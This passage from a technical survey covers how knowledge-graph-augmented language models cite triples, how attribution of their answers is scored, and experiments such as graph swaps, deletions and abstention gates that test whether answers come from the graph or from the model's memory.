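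Both answers were right and both traces were complete, so neither an accuracy score nor a count of working links would have revealed the errors. They were found only when someone read the trace. If the query returns nothing, there is no trace to read. This happened with a question about the birth date of the father of a man named Aldobrandino. The graph contained both the family relation and the birth date, but the query could not connect them because they were stored under two different identifiers for the father.

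El Amrani and Galárraga ran 400 questions, half from 2WikiMultihop and half from MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. The system returned an answer to 327 and a complete trace for 311 (193 of the 200 2WikiMultihop questions and 118 of the 200 MuSiQue questions). The conditions favored the system, because the graphs came only from passages known to be relevant and the language model could see the expected answer and the reasoning behind it. The counts measure how often the system produces a trace, and they would probably be lower for new questions.

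GraphRAGProv has no fallback when a query fails. Other systems that build graphs from documents usually have one, and they seem to need it. El Amrani and Galárraga cite KAG, which could answer only 34% of questions on 2WikiMultihop and 18% on MuSiQue from its retrieved subgraphs, and also searched the text for the rest. The fallback gives the user more answers, but those answers come without a derivation.

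### Models trained to look facts up

A query returns only items such as names and dates. To get prose that can be traced back to triples, researchers have trained models to look up a fact whenever a sentence needs one.

*Barack's Wife Hillary* (Logan et al., 2019) describes an early version, the knowledge graph language model. Before each word, the model chose whether to mention a new entity, mention something related to an entity already in the text, or write an ordinary word. To mention something related, it picked the earlier entity and a relation, and could then copy a name from the graph. After "Super Mario Land is a", for example, it could pick the game and the relation "publication date" and write "1989". When Logan and colleagues changed Barack Obama's birth date in the graph to March 21, 2013, the model's top predictions changed from "August", "4" and "1961" to "March", "21" and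 "2013".

Some words had more than one possible trace. "Game Boy" can appear in that sentence because the game runs on it or because Nintendo makes it, and the model calculated a word's probability by summing over all such explanations. Even after picking an entity, the model could choose a word from its ordinary vocabulary instead of copying the entity's name.

Neural networks have changed a great deal since then, and the main difficulty now is that large models memorise so many facts that they may not need the lookup. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent the memorising. They had a language model go through about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, mark the facts, and insert a lookup before each one. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples. They then trained new models on the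 annotated text with a modified loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 if the token $x_t$ is part of a value that the database returned, and 1 otherwise. In "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", the model gets no penalty for failing to predict "Ajaccio", so training does little to make it store that fact. It does get a penalty for failing to produce the lookup (Napoleon, place of birth), so it learns to look up the value instead.

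While generating text, the model produces an entity and a relation, and a program searches the database for the closest match and inserts its value. The match is approximate, so the program can return a fact about an entity with a similar name. The database can also be wrong, because a language model extracted it from text. In either case, a user can see which entry the value came from.

Zhao and colleagues compared a model of 382 million parameters with an ordinary one trained on the same text. They then switched the database off:

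| Model | Facts in biographies that a trusted source supports | Short statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained with lookups | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Trained with lookups, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The biographies depended heavily on the database, but the statements depended on it less, since the model completed 38.5% of them without it. Some of these may have been easy guesses, and the model may have learned some facts from mentions that the annotation missed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that masking the loss reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

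This method requires training a model from scratch, and its database comes from the training text. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) instead started with an existing model and graph. They sampled facts from YAGO, a public graph of 109 million triples, and had GPT-5 mini write paragraphs containing lookups. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these paragraphs with the same kind of masked loss. KARLA gives each relation its own token, so the model can't look up a relation that the graph lacks. When the model could write relations as ordinary text, up to 11% of its lookups used relations that do not exist.

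If the graph has no matching triple, the program inserts a failure mark and the model continues from memory. The training data contained such failures in 10% of lookups so that the model would learn to handle them. A reader can see which values came from the graph and where a lookup failed. But the model can also write a fact without attempting a lookup, which leaves no mark.

The software guarantees that every inserted value belongs to a real triple with the subject and relation that the program looked up, but the model has to select the right subject and relation. On new paragraphs, the version with four billion parameters named the right subject 99.7% of the time but the right relation only 91.2%. Some of these differences may be harmless, because several relations can suit the same sentence. But if the model writes "was born in" and then looks up a place of death, the sentence will be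 false even though the value comes from a real triple. A separate program also has to match each name to an entity, as in GCR, and can pick the wrong person. If a lookup has several answers, such as the awards that Elvis Presley won, the program picks one at random.

Crespin and colleagues tested whether KARLA's values come from the graph. For each of 400 entities, they replaced all the facts with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might receive London's population and area. Then they asked 1,072 questions and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered graph. KARLA scored 96.1%, while the same underlying model scored 87.3% when the altered triples were in its prompt instead. The gap was wider for the best-known quarter of the entities (95.6% against 77.8%), where the model's memory is strongest. KARLA's remaining errors came mostly from choosing the wrong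 relation or entity.

This is good evidence that the looked-up triples determine the values, but it doesn't cover the text the model wrote itself. In the test paragraphs, the graph supplied 22% of the tokens for YAGO and 13% for PrimeKG, a medical graph. KARLA also can't yet follow a path of several hops in one query, because it performs only single lookups.

KARLA was also more accurate than a model with the graph in its prompt on PopQA's questions about obscure entities, with 80.9% against 56.2% for the four-billion-parameter model. Part of that lead came from short descriptions of the question's entities, which KARLA adds to the prompt. Without them it scored 67.0%. Crespin and colleagues think the descriptions help the model plan its lookups. Some may also contain the answer, such as "English film director" when the question asks for the person's occupation. An answer taken from a description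 does not come from the triple that the trace displays.

The most recent system in this line, presented in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), queries its knowledge base with a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a named entity and relation. With only 360 million parameters, it performs about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Both are older models now, but far larger. The system still copies what the knowledge base returns, so a user can inspect the returned entry. But a vector is much harder to read than (Napoleon, place of birth), so it is harder to tell whether the query was for the right thing.

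### What it means for a triple to support a sentence

All of these methods leave some of the wording to a model, except when a database returns a bare answer, so someone has to judge whether the linked triples support the sentence. The usual standard is the test from Rashkin and colleagues, "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. They call a statement that passes Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

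Before applying the test, a judge has to work out what the statement means in context. After a question about George Harrison's first album, "He was 25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the judge tests that sentence instead. The judge also has to fix the time at which the statement is read. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" follows from his date of death, November 29, 2001, if someone reads it today, but it would not have followed in 2010. If the judge can't work out what a statement means, it fails without being checked for support.

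Even then, the result depends on what the judge already knows. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows that these films make up the trilogy. Triples probably raise this problem more often than passages do because they leave out so much context. For example, (JaMarcus Russell, team, Oakland Raiders) supports "Russell played for the Raiders" if the reader knows that "team" refers to a club someone played for.

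Human judgement is slow, so Li, Cao and colleagues defined scores for KaLMA that a program can compute. Suppose the question is "Where was JaMarcus Russell born, and which team did he play for?" The minimum knowledge set has two triples:

- (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile)
- (JaMarcus Russell, team, Oakland Raiders)

The system answers "Russell was born in Mobile. He played for the Oakland Raiders." It attaches citations A and B to the first sentence and citation C to the second:

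| Citation | In the graph? | In the minimum set? | Does the sentence imply the citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: (JaMarcus Russell, school, Williamson High School) | Yes | No | No |
| C: (Oakland Raiders, player, JaMarcus Russell) | No | No | Yes |

Correctness is the share of citations that exactly match a triple in the supplied graph, which is 2/3 here. Precision is the share that are also in the minimum set, 1/3. Recall is the share of the minimum set that the answer cites, 1/2, because it never cites the triple about Russell's team. Their harmonic mean is

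$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 0.4$$

The answer is right. Citation C has the correct fact but reverses the triple, so a program that checks for exact matches rejects it.

On the real test set, GPT-4 had a precision of 36.0% and a recall of 43.6%. Precision in KaLMA measures whether a citation is one of the few triples that the question was built around (its minimum set), so a model that adds a true, well-supported detail about someone's schooling gets a lower score. GPT-4's scores therefore don't mean that most of its citations failed to support their sentences. Human judges also found that the minimum sets fit their questions imperfectly, with a relevance score of 0.84 out of 1 for the more specific version of the questions.

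A separate score, alignment, comes closer to measuring whether a citation supports its sentence. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to check whether the sentence implies the citation. Alignment is 2/3 in the example, and GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the test set.

This check tests whether the sentence implies the triple, whereas the AIS test checks whether the source supports the sentence. A sentence with an invented addition can therefore pass. "Russell was born in Mobile and won three Super Bowls" counts as aligned because it implies the triple about his birthplace, even though that triple doesn't mention the Super Bowl. A sentence that draws a sound but less specific conclusion can fail. "Russell was born in Alabama" follows from his birthplace and the triple (Mobile, state, Alabama), but it doesn't imply that he was born in Mobile.

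Li, Cao and colleagues compared the program's alignment scores with human judgements for three models, using 100 sentence-citation pairs from each. The averages differed by no more than 2.5 points, which is reassuring, but the program and the judges may still have disagreed on individual pairs.

### How reliable automatic scores are

A knowledge graph makes it possible to test the automatic judges themselves, because a program can damage the evidence in a known way. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, took questions from WebQSP and GrailQA, another Freebase test set, and extracted the triples that lead to each answer. They then created four kinds of evidence:

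- supportive: all the triples
- partially supportive: the triples with one, or one branch, deleted
- contradictory: the triples with the answer replaced by another entity of the same type
- irrelevant: a different set of triples about the same subject

ChatGPT turned each set into prose, which gave 161,174 examples with known labels. The false labels in WebQSP matter less here than in question answering, because the task is to judge whether a statement is supported, not whether it is true.

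Most judges were worst at recognising partial support. GPT-4, with a few worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.79 for supportive evidence but only 0.52 for partially supportive evidence. Judges often labelled partial support as full support because the answer and the evidence shared keywords. For instance, one answer states that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but its citation mentions only that Ledger stars in the film. A path with a missing hop would leave this kind of gap.

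Human annotators found that the evidence supported 58% of the individual facts in 200 partially supported answers, while GPT-4 estimated 84%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark raised the F1 of most judges above 0.9 in every category, but it did not make them generally reliable. A fine-tuned Vicuna 13B estimated the share of supported facts at 18%. Its overall score on 215 hand-labelled examples from a different source was 0.38, and further training on a few of them raised it only to 0.52.

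These judges are old, but a judge that works on one dataset and fails on another is still a problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels on several datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for four of the scorers:

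| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | ExpertQA | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| NLI model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| MiniCheck (trained to check claims against sources) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore was the best. The longer evidence in LFQA may be the reason, though Ding and colleagues could not isolate this factor. The NLI model did well on the long answers in HAGRID, where the evidence is much shorter, so long answers alone don't explain the failure. MiniCheck was the most consistent scorer, and no scorer did well on ExpertQA.

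Performance on other datasets was a poor guide to which scorer to use. When Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three of the datasets and applied it to a fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer for that dataset. Always using the NLI model would have worked better, even though it failed on LFQA.

Newer language models judge more consistently across datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets in Ding and colleagues' main comparison, and its score did not collapse on LFQA. But it cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the sampled items. Agreement between two such models also doesn't prove that they are right. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items, they agreed with each other far more than with the human labels (a kappa of 0.83 against about 0.47,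 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of the target data by hand and choosing the scorer that does best on it. This is especially important for citations of triples, because the evidence in all of the paper's datasets was ordinary text. Triples are short, like the claims in AttributedQA, which might favour an NLI model. But NLI models are trained on sentences, so their scores on text may not carry over to bare triples such as (Mobile, state, Alabama).

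## Does the model answer from the graph or from memory?

A triple can support a sentence that the model would have written anyway. To find out whether the graph made a difference, an experimenter has to change the graph and ask the same question again. Crespin and colleagues did this by giving entities such as Paris another entity's facts and checking whether KARLA's answers changed to match.

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" The graph links Paris to France and France to the euro. A model may well have learned this in training too, so the answer "euro" doesn't show whether it came from the graph or from memory.

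### What each change to the graph can show

| Change to the graph | Answer if the model relies on the graph | Answer if it relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a triple on the answer path | None, or a guess | Euro |
| Swap the euro for the French franc | French franc | Euro |
| Add distractors, such as France's former currency | Euro, or a distractor | Euro |
| Replace the graph with one about another question | None, or a wrong answer | Euro |

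Swapping the answer is the most informative change, because the graph and the model's memory then give different answers. Deleting the path or replacing the graph is less informative, because a model that declines to answer may still have the euro in memory but be following an instruction to use only the graph. Adding distractors leaves the right answer in the graph, so an unchanged answer could come from either source. If the model switches to a distractor, it probably used the graph but picked the wrong fact.

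A model can also use the graph and its memory together. Suppose it has memorized that France uses the euro but states this only when the graph contains the matching triple. Deleting the triple would make the model decline to answer, but replacing "euro" with "franc" in the triple would not make it answer "franc". The triple affects whether the model answers, while the word "euro" comes from memory. An experiment that only deletes triples would detect the triple's effect but not the role of memory.

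None of these changes depends on what the model cited. Removing the cited items, as Terrenzi and colleagues did, tests the citations instead.

### Deleting a fact can leave another route to it

*What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" Deleting the triple that names Jaxon Bieber as his brother still leaves a path to the answer, because the graph also records that Justin's parent is Jeremy Bieber and that Jeremy has a child named Jaxon. In other cases the deletion removes every path, and a lower score then only means that the question can no longer be answered from the graph.

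Their test set, BRINK, deletes a triple only if a rule can recover it from what remains. A program finds these rules from patterns in the graph, and it keeps a rule even if the graph contains the conclusion in as few as 30% of the cases where the conditions hold. Even in the Bieber example, the two remaining triples establish a shared parent but not that Jaxon is a brother rather than a sister, so a cautious model could reasonably decline to answer.

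Most systems struggled to recover the deleted facts. They did much better when entities had readable names instead of numbers like "139", which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on memory, since a model can't recall facts about an entity it knows only by an arbitrary number. But names also make a graph easier to read, which would help even a model that didn't rely on memory. When Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, the two that gave relations only as Wikidata codes, such as "P166" for "award received", scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower than the rest.

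The effect of removing triples also depends on the size of the graph. When Wang and colleagues removed the triples nearest the answer, all 13 systems lost between 10.3 and 21.3 F1 points. The four plain language models, which had the graph in their prompts, lost an average of 26.7 points on small graphs and 7.4 on large ones. Larger graphs probably offer more alternative routes to the answer. But the comparison has no run without a graph, so we can't tell whether the models used those routes or answered from memory.

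### Early models with scrambled graphs

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early test of this kind. It tested small classifiers rather than chatbots. One neural network encoded a question and a candidate answer as text, another encoded the part of the graph that linked them, and a final layer scored the question-answer pair. The graph was ConceptNet, which contains triples such as (child, at location, classroom).

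Raman and colleagues trained each model with the real graph, froze it, and then altered the whole graph in one of five ways:

- relation swapping: random pairs of triples exchange their relations
- relation replacement: a triple gets the relation that a scoring model considers least plausible for its two entities
- edge rewiring: a triple's object becomes an entity that had no direct link to the subject
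- edge deletion: all but ten triples disappear
- learned replacement: a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses among implausible relations and gets a reward for keeping the classifier accurate

These are the accuracies of two classifiers, RN and MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
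| None | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

The paper became known for showing that models keep their accuracy with a nonsensical graph, which they did on OpenBookQA but not on CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, the four simpler changes eliminated the graph's entire accuracy gain. Learned replacement preserved a little over half of the gain, but the method was trained to do so. This shows that some graphs that make no sense to people can still help a classifier, but an arbitrary one may not.

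On OpenBookQA, both classifiers still beat the "no graph" score by about five points with almost the entire graph gone, so the facts available at test time can't explain the gain. The no-graph score is identical for RN and MHGRN, evidently because it comes from a separate text-only model. When Raman and colleagues kept the trained classifiers and replaced the graph's encoding with zeros, accuracy was 64.80 for RN and 66.40 for MHGRN. The original graph improved on those scores by only 2.0 and 1.6 points, so much of the apparent benefit must have come from differences between the models or their training.

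They repeated the experiment with two recommender systems, KGCN and RippleNet, which use a graph of facts about songs or films. The measure was AUC, on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Graph | Last.FM, KGCN | Last.FM, RippleNet | MovieLens, KGCN | MovieLens, RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.75 | 50.75 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| Original | 55.99 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relation swapping | 55.98 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
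| Relation replacement | 55.98 | 56.22 | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Edge rewiring | 55.98 | 53.74 | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| Edge deletion | 50.96 | 45.98 | 90.36 | 90.22 |
| Learned replacement | 56.04 | 56.28 | 96.53 | 97.25 |

Changing the relations made almost no difference, but deleting the links removed all or nearly all of the benefit. RippleNet's scores depended on which items were connected, but not on how they were connected. KGCN's scores depended little on either, since they did not fall much when the links led to the wrong items.

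The attention weights in both kinds of classifier were supposed to explain the answers by indicating how much each path or item counts in the model's calculation. Three people rated MHGRN's highest-weighted paths for questions it had answered correctly, on a scale from zero to one. Even with the original, correct graph, the paths were poor explanations. They scored about 0.36 for making sense, and only 0.08 (CommonsenseQA) and 0.11 (OpenBookQA) for relevance to the question and answer. Learned replacement lowered the score for making sense to 0.20 on OpenBookQA and otherwise changed little. The raters agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.19), so small differences in the scores are not meaningful.

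### Replacing the whole graph

Canedo ran a similar test on large language models, which read the triples as text. The correct graph for each of the 125 questions had 50 triples, made up of the answer path and other facts about nearby entities. In the replacement test, each question came with another question's graph.

The models worked under two sets of instructions. The strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts", and the permissive one invited them to use their own knowledge as well. These are the average F1 scores of all six models:

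| Graph in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | Not tested |

Under the strict prompt, the score fell to almost zero without the right graph. The models knew some of the answers, since they scored 0.299 with no graph when a third prompt told them to answer to the best of their knowledge, so the low score shows that they were following the strict instruction. They therefore needed the right graph to answer, but the test can't show that they took their answers from the triples. A model that answers from memory only when the graph confirms the answer would behave the same way.

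Under the permissive prompt, the models still scored 0.231 when given a graph unrelated to the question. Nearly all of that score came from memory, since they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they couldn't.

It would be wrong to conclude that the unrelated graph cost the models 0.396, the difference between 0.627 and 0.231. That difference has two parts:

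$$F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{unrelated}} = (F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{none}}) + (F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{unrelated}})$$

The first part of the loss is the value of the right facts. The second is suppression, or how much an unrelated graph keeps a model from answering from memory. Using the no-graph score of 0.299 as the baseline, the first part is 0.328 and the second is 0.068, so most of the loss comes from missing useful facts.

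Even the 0.068 difference is doubtful, because the 0.299 came from the third prompt and the 0.231 from the permissive one. Canedo acknowledges that the change of prompt could account for part or all of it. The direction of the difference also varied by model. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did better with an unrelated graph than with none (0.387 against 0.334 for GPT-5), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

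### Surrounding facts make little difference

A retriever can also return useless triples along with the answer path. Canedo tested this on four of the six models by replacing every triple outside the answer path with facts from another question's graph. F1 changed by +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031).

A model that already knows the answer can ignore the graph, which could hide an effect here. But on the 48 questions that the models could not answer at all without a graph, the change was only +0.015, and its interval also included zero. The models seem to have found the path among the unrelated facts. The path was not especially hard to find, because it made up 23 of the 50 triples on average and the unrelated facts all concerned one other topic.

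Canedo also measured "evidence faithfulness", the share of cited triples that match a triple in the supplied graph. It fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as the surrounding triples became less relevant. The metric doesn't measure whether the cited triples support the answer or influenced it. Canedo attributes the fall to models citing irrelevant triples more often, but under the paper's definition an irrelevant triple still counts as a match if it is in the prompt. The fall should therefore reflect citations of triples that were not in the prompt.

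This score can also rise while accuracy falls. Making the models list their evidence before answering raised the score by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021.

### How a prompt made graphs look harmful

Canedo initially concluded that a correct graph hurts performance on harder questions, by 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four, but later retracted this. The runs with a graph had used the strict prompt, while the runs without one had let the models answer freely, so the difference reflected the change in prompt as well as the graph.

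The mistake is easy to make. It seems natural to tell a model to use only the supplied facts, and equally natural to drop that instruction when there are no facts to supply. With the strict prompt in both conditions, the graph no longer appears to do harm:

| Strict prompt | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Correct graph | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
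| Difference | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |

The four-hop difference could be due to chance, as there were only 12 four-hop questions. The decline from left to right may be due to a change of test set rather than the number of hops. All the one- and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0, and all those with more hops came from QALD-10, whose graphs often lacked some or all of the answers. For example, the graph for "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond, because a program had matched the name to the wrong Alexander.

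A graph like that could well hurt a model that can answer from memory where Pope is buried. At four hops, the models scored 0.425 with the graph and the permissive prompt, and 0.545 without a graph. These two runs again used different prompts, and only 4 of the 12 graphs contained their full answer. So the retraction removes the evidence that graphs hurt but does not prove that they never do.

Canedo also tried to measure how much the strict instruction lowers the score when the graph is correct, but did not succeed. The strict prompt required a fixed answer format and the permissive one did not, and the scoring program did not reliably parse free-form answers. With a fallback for parsing such answers, the strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045. Without the fallback, it appeared to raise the score by 0.039. Both results were statistically significant. Because the direction of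 the difference depends on the scoring method, the gap between 0.579 and 0.627 can't be taken as the effect of the instruction.

Another way to deal with prompts is to report two scores. *Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) tests systems once with an instruction to refuse when the retrieved evidence is insufficient, and once with permission to use the model's own knowledge. It uses the term "knowledge leaking" for when a system answers from that knowledge instead of the evidence.

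### The same question with five graphs

Pham and colleagues combined several of these changes in one test, GRACE. They took questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, retrieved each answer and its path from Wikidata, and built five versions of the graph for each question. They kept only the questions for which all five versions passed a set of checks, which left 4,028 questions and 20,140 question-graph pairs.

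Each question has four options: the true answer, the entity used in the swapped graph, "Insufficient information to answer", and one more wrong answer. The options and their order never change, but the correct choice depends on the graph. The last column gives the accuracy of a system that always retrieved from the graph before answering:

| Graph | Change | Correct choice in the example | Accuracy |
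|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro | 60.90% |
| Severed | Remove a triple on the answer path | Insufficient information | 54.57% |
| Similar distractors | Add the franc as France's former currency | Euro | 59.29% |
| Hub distractors | Add highly connected entities, such as Europe and the EU | Euro | 59.93% |
| Swapped | Replace the euro with the French franc | French franc | 42.38% |

Distractors did little harm, which agrees with Canedo's result, but swapping the answer lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. Memory is the obvious explanation, since the graph still had a complete path and only its last entity had changed, but the published accuracies do not show how many wrong choices were the remembered answer. A model might also have chosen "insufficient information" because the swapped fact looked wrong. Since the system got 39% of the questions wrong with an intact graph, some of the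 errors on swapped graphs must have been ordinary failures to read the graph.

The swapped graphs also expose a weakness in systems that decide from the question alone whether to consult a graph. Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions the model could answer unaided, so the system could skip retrieval for them. One version skipped 68% of retrievals and lost only 2.3 points on average, but its accuracy on swapped graphs fell to 32.72%. The question is the same in all five cases, so the classifier can't detect when the graph conflicts with the model's memory.

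### Relevant facts may not be sufficient

Pham and colleagues then tried to help the model use the graph by training a small neural network to score how relevant each triple is to the question. They added the scores to the prompt alongside the unchanged graph and kept the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The scores helped on every graph that still supported an answer, but on severed graphs, accuracy fell from 55.41% to 47.39%. If the link from France to the euro is missing, (Paris, capital of, France) is still relevant to the question. Marking it as important draws the model's attention to it without showing that the next link is missing, so the model becomes more likely to answer.

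Relevance is a property of each triple, whereas sufficiency depends on the whole set. The solution was therefore a gate with a separate score, $c(q, S)$, that estimates whether the graph $S$ as a whole supports an answer to question $q$:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{"insufficient information"} & \text{if } c(q, S) < \tau \\ \text{the language model's choice} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

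To train the gate, Pham and colleagues used pairs of intact and severed graphs for the same question. If $\gamma$ is the score before the network converts it to a probability, $C$ the intact graph and $B$ the severed one, part of the training loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \gamma(q, C) + \gamma(q, B)}\right)$$

which is small only when the intact graph scores well above the severed one. The constant $m$ sets the desired margin. A similar term makes a graph score higher with its own question than with someone else's, so that the gate doesn't simply reward graphs that look complete. The threshold $\tau$ comes from 300 other questions.

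| Graph | Complete graph only | With relevance scores | With relevance scores and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76% | 69.02% | 69.02% |
| Severed | 55.41% | 47.39% | 67.85% |
| Similar distractors | 62.14% | 66.63% | 60.10% |

Average accuracy across all five kinds of graph rose from 57.17% to 62.78%. The gate also rejected some graphs that did contain the answer, and accuracy with similar distractors was lower than without any help.

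The result on severed graphs may overstate how well the gate detects them. About 99% of these graphs contain the words "Unknown entity", a by-product of how they were built, and the gate could have learned to look for that phrase. Pham and colleagues point out that the compared systems were given identical graphs, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but only the gate was trained on thousands of graphs in which the phrase revealed the right answer. However, a gate that relied only on the phrase should have caught nearly all the severed graphs, unless the phrase is also common in the other graphs. Repeating the test without the phrase would show whether the gate depends on it.

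GRACE marks a model wrong if it ignores the gap in a severed graph and answers "euro", even though the answer is true. That scoring suits an application in which every answer must come from the graph, but someone who just wants to know France's currency would prefer to get the answer.

### Learning when to decline

Asking the model to abstain is simpler than using a gate. This works when evidence is missing but much less well when the evidence is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on passages of text. A typical question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The misleading version of the passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn, and the other passages in the prompt do not contain the answer.

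When explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6%. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% gave the true one. The prompt also told the models to use only the context, which may be why they so rarely gave the true answer.

Setiawan also had each model answer without any passages, and made the system abstain if the model was confident and its answers with and without the passages conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, because a small model's memory is often less accurate than the passage.

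A model that follows an altered source is scored as right in GRACE and wrong in Setiawan's test. Which scoring is appropriate depends on whether the source deserves more trust than the model. A company's own staff database usually does, while a graph that strangers can edit may not. Instructing the model to check whether the evidence is sufficient can't help it decide whether to trust the source, since a false triple can complete a path just as well as a true one.

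Researchers can also train the language model itself to abstain. *GRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the other system of that name, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to answer and when to decline. Its training data contain equal shares of sufficient and insufficient evidence, because a model that mostly sees one kind can earn a high reward by always making the same choice. The data also come from several different retrievers, which makes insufficient evidence harder to recognise from superficial signs.

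All of these methods make one decision per question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions with several parts, only some of which the evidence covers. For example, if a graph contains Russell's birthplace but not his team, a system asked for both should give the birthplace and decline to name the team.

### When the model already knows the facts

If memory supplies many of the answers, a graph should help most where memory fails. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this with medical questions and four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. An agent wrote graph queries, and the answering model received the results.

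They first used PrimeKG, a public medical graph, and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then invented a graph of fictional drugs and diseases that no model could have seen. Finally, they mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones in a single graph. These are the results for the weakest and strongest models:

| Questions | GPT-4.1 nano, no graph | GPT-4.1 nano, with graph | GPT-5.2, no graph | GPT-5.2, with graph |
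|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71.3% | 72.7% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Invented facts | 23.3% | 98.7% | 21.3% | 100% |
| Mixed graph, textbook facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed graph, invented facts | 22.5% | 100% | 31.2% | 100% |

On MedQA, neither the agent nor a simpler retriever changed any model's score by more than 3.4 points, and all the changes were within the margin of error. An early trial with eight questions had suggested that the graph helped weak models and hurt strong ones, but the pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

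Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the public facts were redundant because the models already knew them. The results on invented facts are strong evidence that a graph helps when a model lacks the knowledge, but the evidence that it helps only then is weaker. MedQA questions describe a patient and often take more than a lookup, and although 82% of the agent's queries returned something, the returned facts may not have been the ones the question needed. On the textbook facts, the models scored 100% without the graph, so they could not improve. Neither result shows that the models ignored the graph, because when the graph and the model's memory give the same answer, accuracy is the same whichever one the model uses.

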